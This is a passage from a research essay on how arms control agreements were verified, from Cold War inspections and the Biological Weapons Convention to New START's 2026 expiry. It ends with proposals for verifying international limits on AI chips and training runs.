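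Such a risk can also be too great. Bush and Scowcroft feared that Gorbachev had angered so many people that hardliners would remove him and undo his changes. Suppose an official was 90% sure that Gorbachev was sincere, but saw only a 65% chance that he or someone like him would still be in charge when it mattered. The official's trust in the Soviet Union would then be about 59%, below the 67% threshold in the earlier example. A bigger sacrifice makes a leader's sincerity easier to believe, but it also makes him more likely to lose power. The fear was reasonable, since hardliners did try to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991.

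### Scientists at the test sites

American and Soviet scientists found it easier to agree than their governments did. Goodby recalls that in technical talks that Eisenhower proposed in 1958, Soviet experts endorsed a system for monitoring a test ban.

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near each country's main nuclear test site. By July American seismologists had set up a station at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk. Two more stations followed.

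The stations recorded background noise, earthquakes and, in September 1987, a few chemical explosions set off for calibration. The seismologists found that the ground was quiet and carried high-frequency waves well, which meant that instruments there could detect much smaller explosions than sceptics had assumed. The stations did not record any Soviet nuclear tests. There were none during the moratorium, and when testing resumed in 1987, the Soviet authorities made the Americans switch off their instruments for each test.

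The project showed that the Soviet Union would let foreigners run instruments close to one of its most secret sites, and supporters of a test ban in the US Congress could use it to answer the claim that Moscow would never allow this. The NRDC and the Academy went on to arrange other visits, including one in 1989 when American scientists measured radiation from a nuclear warhead aboard the *Slava*, a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. These efforts did not yet bind anyone, because the American government had not asked for them and was wary of them.

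In 1988 the two governments ran their own experiment to settle an old dispute over the size of Soviet underground tests. A treaty signed in 1974 limited such tests to 150 kilotons (the force of 150,000 tons of TNT), but the United States had never ratified it, and the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken it. At least part of the disagreement came from geology. The hard rock under the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk transmits seismic waves with less loss than the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked larger on a distant seismometer than an American one of the same size.

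In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its nuclear explosions at close range, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk in September. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and the speed of the crushing gave the size of the blast. Both sides could then compare this figure with the seismic readings and correct for the difference in rock between the two sites. Negotiators used the results to write new verification rules for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The presidents signed these rules in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December, 16 years after it was signed.

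The experiment corrected an instrument that had made the Soviet Union look worse than it was, without changing Soviet intentions. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a mistaken reading does lasting harm when only one side knows about it, but here the two sides corrected the reading together. Rivals that plan to monitor each other's data centres could do something similar by first testing their tools on harmless work.

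### Inspection becomes routine

In September 1986, 35 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and nearly all of Europe, adopted the Stockholm Document, a set of confidence-building measures that required no cuts in weapons. Governments had to announce large military exercises 42 days in advance and invite observers to the biggest ones. Each country could be inspected up to three times a year and had no right to refuse, and inspectors could arrive within 36 hours of asking.

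The Soviet Union had never before agreed to compulsory inspections of military activity on its territory. Gorbachev sent Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the general staff, to Stockholm to announce the change, which made it hard for other officers to oppose it. American inspectors watched a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987.

The INF Treaty went much further. Inspectors first checked each side's declared list of missiles and bases, then watched the missiles being destroyed, and afterwards could return at short notice a limited number of times each year. The United States also stationed up to 30 people outside the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, because the factory still made a permitted missile whose first stage closely resembled that of a banned one. Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. In March 1990, however, the two sides disagreed over an X-ray scanner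 at Votkinsk, and Soviet officials let several missiles leave unscanned before negotiators settled the dispute.

American officials were more reluctant to be inspected than they had expected. They had proposed a right to search suspicious sites almost anywhere, perhaps assuming that the Soviet Union would refuse. When Gorbachev seemed willing to accept very intrusive inspections, US intelligence agencies and defence companies began to worry about what Soviet inspectors would see in the United States. The US government then settled for inspections at an agreed list of sites.

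At the signing ceremony, Reagan quoted a Russian proverb that the writer Suzanne Massie had taught him: "Trust, but verify." Gorbachev remarked that Reagan repeated it at every meeting, and Reagan answered, "I like it." The proverb makes more sense if trust is a probability, because a government that trusted its rival completely would not need to check. A state that sees a 50% chance of its rival complying may be unwilling to sign an agreement without inspections but willing to sign one in which inspectors would catch most cheating early. Later American officials altered the proverb to show how little they trusted a rival. Secretary of State John Kerry changed it to "verify and verify" for Syria's chemical weapons in 2013, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo changed it to "distrust and verify" for China in 2020.

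### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil had competed for influence in South America since independence, and by the 1970s both had nuclear programmes. Neither had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered unfair to countries without nuclear weapons. Each built uranium enrichment plants that were closed to international inspectors, and military officers ran or influenced much of the work.

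Relations between Argentina and Brazil began to thaw in 1979, when they and Paraguay settled a long dispute over dams on the Paraná river. In 1980 the Argentine and Brazilian military governments signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation. Argentina's government told Brazil's president before announcing in 1983 that it could enrich uranium, and Brazil gave Argentina the same advance notice about its own enrichment in 1987.

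By then both countries had civilian presidents. In July 1987 Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina took José Sarney of Brazil to the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, which Argentina had kept secret until 1983. In April 1988 Sarney showed Alfonsín the Brazilian navy's enrichment plant at Aramar. The visits verified very little, since a president cannot tell by looking how much uranium a plant has produced. But each president had shown his rival something his own officers would have preferred to hide, which is the kind of evidence Bowen thinks governments look for. The visits also helped the presidents assert control over their own armed forces.

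Formal checks came last. In July 1991 Argentina and Brazil agreed to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes and to set up a joint agency, ABACC, to verify this. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. In December the two governments also agreed to full inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both had long resisted. Accepting inspections from each other first, on equal terms, may have made this easier.

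The agreement between Argentina and Brazil is a limited precedent for the United States and China. Argentina and Brazil had not fought each other since the 1850s, neither had yet built a nuclear weapon, and both were short of money. Their new governments also wanted closer trade. They reached mutual inspection after 11 years of gradually improving relations, and AI developers may move too fast to give governments that much time.

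### What changed American minds

Soviet economic decline is the simplest explanation for the end of the Cold War. *Power, interests and trust* (Forsberg, 1999) sets it out before arguing for another. The Soviet Union could not afford a new arms race, so it sought better relations with the West, and by 1990 it had no good way to stop events it disliked. This explains well why Gorbachev wanted to cut his forces, but less well why Americans came to believe him, because a hostile government that had run out of money would have made cuts too. Eisenhower's officials had dismissed Soviet troop cuts in 1956 for that reason, and in 1989 some American analysts still thought Gorbachev only wanted time to recover.

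Schneider and colleagues tried to separate the explanations statistically. They used a database that scores reported events between countries as cooperative or hostile, and added up the scores for Soviet behaviour towards the United States in each of the 504 months from 1948 to 1989. Gorbachev's arrival raised the monthly score by about 35 points, immediately and permanently. His roughly 20 individual arms control initiatives had no detectable further effect. Reagan's inauguration did not make American policy measurably more hostile, since relations had already worsened under President Carter.

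These results are weaker evidence against GRIT than they look. The test measures how the Soviet Union behaved, so it cannot show whether the initiatives changed anyone's mind in Washington. All the initiatives also came after Gorbachev took office, which makes their effect very hard to separate from his. The data may also miss tacit bargaining, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. The results do support the simpler point that it mattered who was in charge.

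Forsberg compares two disputes. In 1990 Gorbachev accepted a reunified Germany inside NATO, but he refused to return the Kurile Islands to Japan, although Germany was no more powerful than Japan and the Soviet Union had much more at stake in Europe. Forsberg argues that this was because Soviet and German leaders had come to trust each other, while Soviet and Japanese leaders had not. But Gorbachev also had less control over the outcome in Germany. East Germany was collapsing whatever he did, whereas Soviet troops held the Kuriles securely, so he could keep the islands by doing nothing.

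Changes inside the Soviet Union probably did more to win Americans' trust than most of its foreign policy. Mark Haas, a political scientist whose 2007 study Bowen cites, compared American leaders' views of the Soviet threat with shifts in Soviet power, foreign policy and domestic politics, and found that those views most closely tracked domestic ideological change. In 1986 Gorbachev released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile, which Secretary of State George Shultz said had impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest critics. Between 1986 and 1988 the number of exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from about 1,000 to 80,000. Reagan's ambassador told him that the latest plans for political reform meant the Soviet Union would never be the same, and days later Reagan said in Red Square that the "evil empire" belonged to another era.

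Political scientists have recently modelled why domestic decisions can work when trust is too low for arms control. A country that scraps missiles depends on its rival to do the same, but if it frees its dissidents, it gets most of the benefits and drawbacks whatever its rival does.

The trust threshold from the assurance game shows how much this matters. Let β be the share of a decision's payoff that does not depend on the rival. A trustworthy state that expects a hostile response gets βR + (1 − β)S if it goes ahead and βT + (1 − β)P if it does not. It therefore goes ahead when

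β ≥ (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)]

The right side equals the trust threshold. In the basic example, a trustworthy state with no trust in its rival would still carry out a reform if at least 67% of the payoff didn't depend on the rival. The reform can be as large as the state likes, whereas a first arms agreement has to fit Kydd's narrow range of stakes. Gorbachev's reforms were revolutionary at a time when even modest arms agreements seemed risky.

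A state's domestic decisions are informative about its foreign intentions only if the two are correlated, and the correlation can be weak. Illiberal decisions can also reassure another state, as in 1958, when Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt reassured Washington by cracking down on Egyptian Communists. A government might impose strict safety rules on its own AI companies because it fears an accident at home. Its rival could learn something from that, but less if the rules also protected the government's control over the technology.

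Personal contact has a mixed record. Reagan's opinion of Gorbachev changed over several meetings, starting in Geneva in 1985. Bush stayed doubtful after meeting Gorbachev in New York on the day of the United Nations speech, and Bowen finds no sign that the meeting affected his judgement. The Malta meeting seems to have had more influence, but it took place three weeks after the Berlin Wall fell, when Bush had much other evidence to go on.

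These explanations are compatible. Suri (2024), in *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, emphasizes both the leaders and the economic and social changes around them. *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999) accepts that GRIT helped end the military confrontation but argues that the Cold War was about more than weapons. The evidence here suggests that economic weakness gave Gorbachev a reason to make concessions, and that his domestic reforms made those concessions more credible to Americans.

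### Whether inspection created trust or followed it

The Stockholm Document dates from September 1986, before most of the trust between the United States and the Soviet Union had developed. American officials still thought Soviet aims were hostile, and Reagan's view did not really change until the following year. An inspecting state needs little trust because it is asking for evidence, but the state being inspected needs more, since it has to believe that the inspectors will not use their visit to choose targets or steal secrets.

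By agreeing to inspections, the Soviet Union may have reassured Washington before inspectors had found anything. A government planning to cheat has more to hide, so it should be less willing to let inspectors in. A refusal is harder to interpret, since the Soviet Union had turned down inspections for decades partly to hide how weak it was.

In South America, trust came before inspections. Argentina and Brazil had settled their main territorial dispute, become democracies and exchanged presidential visits before they let inspectors in. ABACC, their joint inspection agency, mostly preserved existing trust by giving each country a way to keep checking the other when new presidents took over.

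Inspections in one area do little by themselves to open others. American inspections of Soviet bases in Antarctica had no obvious effect on access to Soviet missile sites over the next two decades. Those sites opened only under a leader who wanted to open them. A good inspection record also does not bind later governments. Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Argentine and Brazilian inspectors, by contrast, still visit each other's nuclear plants.

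## Arms agreements that states could not fully check

Governments have signed some arms agreements without any way to check the most important promises, and the United States and Russia recently lost most of their checks partway through a treaty's term. Some of these agreements held up surprisingly well, but the Soviet Union secretly ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history while bound by another.

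### The Biological Weapons Convention

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction. Its members, including the United States and the Soviet Union, promised never to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins for hostile use. They could still keep small quantities for peaceful work such as making vaccines.

The negotiators created no inspectorate. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States accepted this partly because it expected to lose little if the Soviet Union cheated. President Nixon had already ended the American germ weapons programme in November 1969, after his advisers concluded that such weapons were unreliable and that a country with nuclear weapons did not need them.

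Soviet leaders came to the opposite conclusion at about the same time. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates their decision to build a second generation of germ weapons to between 1969 and 1971. Soviet scientists had worked with germs found in nature since the 1920s, and would now use genetic engineering to create strains better suited to war.

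In 1973 the government set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical agency, as a cover for this work, according to The Guardian (2001). In his memoir *Biohazard*, Ken Alibek, the agency's former first deputy chief, describes more than forty sites across Russia and Kazakhstan. Estimates of the workforce run as high as 65,000. These accounts cover only the supposedly civilian part of the programme. Zilinskas believes the Defence Ministry ran a larger and more important part, about which outsiders know almost nothing.

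A vaccine plant and a biological weapons plant use much the same equipment, and satellite images cannot show what is growing inside. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible.

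It took insiders to expose the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected in October 1989, and Alibek followed in autumn 1992, according to CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland. When Pasechnik defected, the Soviet Union had been violating the convention for 14 years, ever since it took effect.

Because of Pasechnik's evidence, American and British experts toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and Soviet officials toured American sites that December. Many in Moscow had assumed that the United States had hidden its own programme rather than ended it, but the Soviet visitors found no working weapons plants. The lack of inspections had also helped this false suspicion last for two decades.

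In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation and ordered the programme to stop. That September Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to let one another visit suspect sites. The visits began with non-military laboratories. Russian teams also visited plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer, and claimed to see signs of past weapons work there. The three governments never agreed on rules for entering military laboratories, and the process gradually ended in the mid-1990s. In a 2012 history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas conclude that officials did not obey Yeltsin's order. Under his successor, Vladimir Putin, Russian officials again described the Soviet programme as purely defensive.

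Yeltsin may well have been sincere, but he did not control the officers who ran the laboratories. Visitors also had trouble interpreting what they saw, because much of the equipment had legitimate uses.

In a separate effort, members of the convention tried to add a general inspection system. In 1992 and 1993 a group of government experts assessed 21 methods of checking compliance, from reading scientific journals to taking samples and giving workers medical examinations, and concluded that some would help. Negotiators then met 24 times between 1995 and 2001. Their chairman's 210-page draft would have created an organisation to make regular visits to declared sites and investigate suspicious ones.

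In July 2001 the administration of George W. Bush rejected both the draft and the approach behind it. It argued that the protocol would not improve compliance and would endanger American defence and commercial secrets. Critics, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, thought this undermined the wider effort against such weapons. The visits to Russia support part of the American argument, since experts who reached the right buildings still left with unanswered questions. But an inspectorate could at least have routinely asked for access, and a refusal would have been informative to the other members. Since then, the members have relied on voluntary consultations and on annual declarations that many of them do not submit.

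### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

On September 27, 1991, a month after hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev, President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts in American tactical nuclear weapons, short-range weapons meant for use on the battlefield or at sea. Sokov and Potter list three main pledges in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*. The United States would eliminate all its ground-launched tactical weapons, take all nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines, and cut its stock of nuclear gravity bombs by about two-thirds.

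Gorbachev largely matched these pledges eight days later. Yeltsin repeated them in January 1992, after the Soviet Union broke up, and promised a somewhat deeper cut in weapons carried by aircraft. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2016) show that Bush took up ideas Gorbachev had proposed years earlier.

The pledges had no legal force and came with no inspections, but they led the two countries to withdraw perhaps 17,000 weapons from service, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation. No arms control treaty has removed so many weapons so quickly.

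The United States could accept unverified promises because it had little to lose. Its army no longer needed nuclear artillery to stop a Soviet advance through Germany, since the Warsaw Pact had dissolved that summer. American officials worried more that a collapsing Soviet state would lose control of warheads spread across its republics. Even a partial Soviet withdrawal would reduce that danger, and spending years negotiating inspections would prolong it.

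In the assurance game, this means that S, the payoff from cooperating with a cheat, was nearly as high as P, the payoff from mutual hostility. Raising S from 0 to 1.8 in the earlier example would lower the trust threshold from 67% to 17%.

In 2004 an American official said Russia had not entirely fulfilled its commitments, particularly on ground-launched weapons. Russia replied that it had carried out nearly all of them and had no obligation to complete them, because they were gestures of goodwill. The dispute is hard to settle because the two governments never told each other how many tactical weapons they had at the start.

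Outside estimates now put Russia's tactical arsenal at 1,000 to 2,000 warheads, compared with well over 10,000 in the Soviet Union in 1991. Even if the American complaint is right, Russia got rid of most of the Soviet warheads. But the remaining arsenal is much larger than the American one, and no agreement limits it.

### New START and its inspections

New START, the treaty the United States and Russia signed in 2010, began with much better checks. From 2018, it limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

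Under New START, each country could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. At a missile base, the hosts first told the inspectors how many warheads were on each missile. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts could cover to hide the warheads' design.

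Such spot checks are much better at catching large violations than small ones. If a tenth of one side's missiles carried more warheads than it had declared, ten inspections of randomly chosen missiles would have a 65% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one in 50 did, the chance would be 18%.

The two sides also exchanged data twice a year and told each other whenever they moved a weapon or changed its status. By 2020, when the pandemic halted visits, they had carried out 328 inspections and sent 19,852 notifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*.

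The inspections never restarted. Russia blocked them in August 2022, six months after it invaded Ukraine, and postponed a meeting of the treaty's joint commission that November, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation recounts. On February 21, 2023, Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. A week later, Russia stopped sending data and notifications but promised to stay within the treaty's limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and began withholding its own data in response.

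In September 2022 Russia declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. After that, the United States had to estimate the number. It judged that Russia "likely did not exceed" the limit in 2023, according to Lawfare. For 2024, the US State Department concluded in its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) that Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number for part of the year, but it had high confidence that there was no large-scale Russian activity above the limits.

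Satellites can photograph a missile silo but cannot show how many warheads the missile carries. American officials could therefore judge compliance with the limits on launchers much better than compliance with the limit on warheads. The State Department admitted that even full inspections would have left some doubt about the exact number of warheads. It also concluded that the violations did not threaten American security, which is plausible, since a few extra warheads make little difference between countries that have about 1,500 each.

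The American reports do not show that the two countries could have continued like this indefinitely. Three years is a short time, and American analysts started with more than a decade of inspections and data. Their estimates would probably have grown less certain as that information aged.

### Expiry and the Shenzhen declaration

New START expired on February 5, 2026. Russia and the United States had already used the only extension it allowed. In September 2025, Putin had offered to observe the treaty's main limits for one more year if the United States did the same.

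The Arms Control Association's fact sheet says the United States did not respond to this offer, but the association's director, Daryl Kimball, writes in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that President Trump turned it down. Both are probably right. Washington seems to have sent no formal answer before the treaty expired, and the day before expiry the Russian Foreign Ministry announced that neither side was bound any longer, Antiwar.com (2026) reported. On February 6, Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, publicly rejected keeping to the limits, arguing that they failed to restrain Russia's arsenal and left out China's growing one, according to The Washington Times (2026).

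Reports also said that American and Russian envoys had shaken hands on staying within the limits for six months. On February 17, a journalist asked the State Department's Christopher Yeaw about a "gentlemen's agreement," and he replied, "I know of no such agreement," according to RFE/RL's *New START*. Antiwar.com noted that there was no sign by then that either country had deployed more weapons.

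Putin's offer covered the treaty's numerical limits but not its definitions or inspections. The arms control analysts Lewis and Stein (2026) discuss why this matters in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. Under the treaty, the United States had disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines, apparently in a way it could reverse. Without agreed counting rules, each government could decide for itself whether a reopened tube counted, and so could keep its promise by changing what it counted.

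Washington still had reasons to accept. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster if both sides dropped the limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. But Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the limits belonged to a time before China's nuclear expansion. That is a good argument against accepting the limits for another decade, but a weaker one against accepting them for a single year, which would have delayed an American build-up only slightly.

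In August 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. On November 11 Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization said they regretted that Russia's offer to keep the status quo of New START had come to nothing, according to the Russian state media report *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (Sputnik, 2026).

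Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen eight days later. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no deadline or format for it and did not commit to a new treaty, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*.

Kimball finds the declaration useful but "woefully insufficient". The same three countries, with France and Britain, made a stronger statement in 2022, and all five have held formal talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recalls that Reagan and Gorbachev used the same sentence about nuclear war in 1985, two years before they signed the INF Treaty. But that treaty followed real Soviet concessions. The Shenzhen declaration limits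 no weapons, so the three governments have almost nothing to check.

### India and Pakistan exchange lists

India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January 1 since 1992, under a December 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Perkovich notes in *No Losers* that they have never held official talks on nuclear arms control, so this is a rare nuclear agreement between them.

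Neither country can inspect the other to check that its list is complete, and each reportedly suspected the other of leaving a plant off its first list. They have still kept exchanging lists through the Kargil war of 1999, a long military standoff in 2001 and 2002, and several days of missile and air strikes in May 2025.

A government gains little by cheating on the lists. If it leaves out a site, it keeps the location secret but loses the protection of listing it. An attack on a listed site would be obvious at once, and could spread radioactive material across a densely populated region that includes the attacker's own territory. The agreement also requires very little of either country, since neither has to give up any weapons.

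### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 of its strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. In December 1994 Ukraine joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. In exchange, Russia, the United States and Britain promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and not to use force or economic pressure against it. They also agreed to consult if questions arose about these commitments, but they did not promise to defend Ukraine.

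The other parties could see that Ukraine was keeping its side of the Budapest Memorandum, and the last warheads left for Russia in 1996. Ukraine would know immediately if Russian troops crossed its border. That happened in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea, and again on a far larger scale in 2022. Russian officials argued that the memorandum had only ruled out a nuclear attack. Putin suggested that the 2014 revolution in Kyiv had created a new state to which Russia had made no promises.

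Ukraine asked for consultations in March 2014, but Russia did not attend. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions and later sent weapons, but did not fight.

The warheads might not have protected Ukraine had it kept them. Russia controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed time and money to make the weapons usable, while facing pressure from both Moscow and Washington. But Ukraine gave them up irreversibly in return for a promise that Russia could break at any time. The parties could check nearly everything in the agreement, and better inspections would not have helped. The Budapest Memorandum may be the most worrying precedent for a country asked to let a rival deploy advanced AI first.

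### When unchecked promises last

The cases differ in how much a state could gain by cheating, what its rivals could see, and how well the parties got along.

| Agreement | Gain from breaking it | What others could see | Relations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Large, in Soviet eyes | Very little | Improving in 1972 | The Soviet Union violated it from the start |
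| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | Small | Some withdrawals, but not stored warheads | Good | Both sides made huge cuts, but dispute whether Russia finished |
| New START without inspections | Small | Launchers, but not warheads | Very bad | Russia roughly kept the limits until expiry |
| India–Pakistan lists | Small | Any attack, but not missing sites | Usually bad | Exchanges continue |
| Budapest Memorandum | Large, in Russian eyes | Almost everything | Fairly good in 1994 | Russia broke it openly after 20 years |

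This is a small sample, and some apparent successes may involve violations that nobody has found. If outsiders had a 5% chance each year of getting firm proof of the Soviet germ programme, the programme would have had about a 49% chance of staying secret for 14 years. Historians assessing the convention in 1988 might have counted it as a qualified success.

How much a state could gain by cheating fits the outcomes best, but is easier to judge afterwards than in advance. In 1972 American officials could reasonably have thought that nobody would gain much by breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, because they had just decided that germ weapons were not worth having. Soviet leaders thought they were. According to Zilinskas, Soviet biology had also fallen behind, and scientists promoted the military uses of genetic engineering to get the new techniques into their institutes. Some of the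 gain therefore went to people who wanted better laboratories. A foreign government that considered only military advantage would have missed this.

The gain from cheating can also change after states sign an agreement. Genetic engineering was only just becoming practical when states signed the convention. Perkovich argues that a state may start to consider cheating or withdrawing if the military balance has shifted against it since an agreement, and suggests that Russia may have seen the INF Treaty this way. With AI, a limit that is easy for a company or government to keep one year could be very tempting to break the next.

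Satellites and other national technical means help when the forbidden object is large. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Soviet leaders eventually admitted the violation and dismantled the radar. Remote monitoring has even supported limits that were not legally binding. The 1972 freeze on missile launchers expired in 1977, and the US Senate never approved its successor, but both countries largely kept to the agreed numbers until 1986. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* calls February 2026 the first time since 1972 without a treaty cap on strategic weapons, but no such cap was legally in force for some years after the freeze expired.

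Detecting a violation protects a state only if someone can respond to it. The United States could have answered a large Soviet missile build-up with one of its own, so satellite photographs gave it protection. Ukraine could see Russian troops in 2014 but lacked the means to force them out.

How well states get along is a poor guide to whether they will keep their agreements. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme during the détente of the early 1970s, while it was signing missile agreements with the United States. India and Pakistan have kept exchanging lists of their nuclear facilities through periods of fighting, and Russia apparently made no large additions to its deployed warheads while at war with Ukraine, which the United States was arming.

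Relations seem to matter more for whether states make an agreement or renew it. Bush and Gorbachev exchanged sweeping pledges within eight days when each wanted the other to succeed. In 2025 a much more modest Russian offer produced no agreement. Cold War critics said that arms control was possible only when relations were so good that nobody needed it. Perkovich thinks this is only partly right, because restraint can also improve relations. The test-site visits and inspections of the 1980s support his view, but the New START limits did not stop relations from collapsing.

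Perkovich also argues that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements, while the United States has tended to withdraw from them. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002 and later the nuclear deal with Iran, although the other side was complying in both cases. He suggests that cheating is less risky for governments without opposition parties or a free press, which fits the Soviet programme. Inspections help against secret cheating but don't stop a rival from withdrawing openly. New START guarded against sudden withdrawal by requiring three months' notice, which is about as long as AI companies now take to release a new model.

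## What can be verified about AI development and deployment

An AI agreement could regulate how many chips each country owns, how large a training run may be, what tests a system must pass before release, what research is allowed, what people may use a system for, or what goals it pursues. Of these, chip ownership is the easiest to verify, because inspectors can count chips, and a system's goals are the hardest. Inspectors cannot read the goals, which are stored somewhere in a file of numbers that even the developer can't fully interpret.

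Nuclear inspectors can learn a lot about what a country's uranium is for by measuring how enriched it is. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that computations leave no comparable physical trace. A chip used to design a weapon looks the same afterward as one used to answer customers' emails. Nuclear inspectors can also time their visits by estimating how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb, but nobody can forecast AI progress well enough to time inspections this way.

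### Counting chips

Most proposals for checking an AI agreement start with compute, the specialised chips and processing capacity used to train and run AI systems. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory used with them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre, but they would need permission from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands as well as the United States and China.

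Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has identified the buildings for only 15% of the total, partly because it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million chips to an owner, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

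A state can search for hidden data centres by satellite without anyone's permission, because large ones have unusual cooling equipment. In one test, a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre in the sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. From above, the cooling equipment for 1,000 such chips looks much like a hospital's or a supermarket's. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out that an owner could hide a facility with tens of thousands of chips. They acknowledge that their detection threshold rests on a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

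Whether satellite monitoring is good enough depends on the limit set for training runs. Four published proposals would ban runs above a ceiling somewhere between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, 10,000 H100 chips would need about a month for a run of 10²⁵ operations and about eight years for one of 10²⁷. Satellites would give useful protection under the highest ceiling but very little under the lowest, which 1,000 of these chips could reach in a month. Governments would also have to lower the ceiling over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing.

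### Checking large training runs

A verifier needs the cooperation of the data centre's owner to check what known chips are doing. In the basic method, the owner declares all the work the chips did, and the verifier checks that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. The verifier can also rerun random pieces of the declared work on separate computers and compare the results.

A data centre's owner will not want to give a verifier its models and its customers' data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device on every cable into and out of the data centre. The device would compute short digital fingerprints ("hashes") of all the data that passed, and give the verifier only those. The verifier could later pick some of the fingerprints and require the owner to feed the matching data into a secure facility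 for checking. If the owner had altered the data, it would no longer match its fingerprint. If one record in every 1,000 were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record.

Cankaya and colleagues have specified this device but not built it, though they think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months. It would stop an owner from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work, but it could not directly prevent the work. It also would not cover data centres that the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya's separate research note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, lists open engineering questions about devices deeper inside a data centre, including whether manufacturers could make enough of them in time.

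Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested a simpler method, measuring how much data moves between machines without looking at its content. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates, while separate copies of a finished model, each answering its own users, exchange almost nothing. On two machines with two chips each, training moved about a gigabyte per second between the machines, and answering questions moved about 10 kilobytes per second, roughly 100,000 times less. A cap of one megabyte per second would separate the two, although image generation came close to it, peaking at 0.7 megabytes per second.

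They also tried a published training method that cut communication by about 99%, and they report that the cap still worked against it. This is encouraging, but the experiment used only four chips, far fewer than a real data centre has. Newer training methods may communicate even less, and in the simplest version of the scheme the owner reports its own traffic. Developers also increasingly improve models by having them attempt tasks and learn from the results, and much of that work consists of generating text, as ordinary use does.

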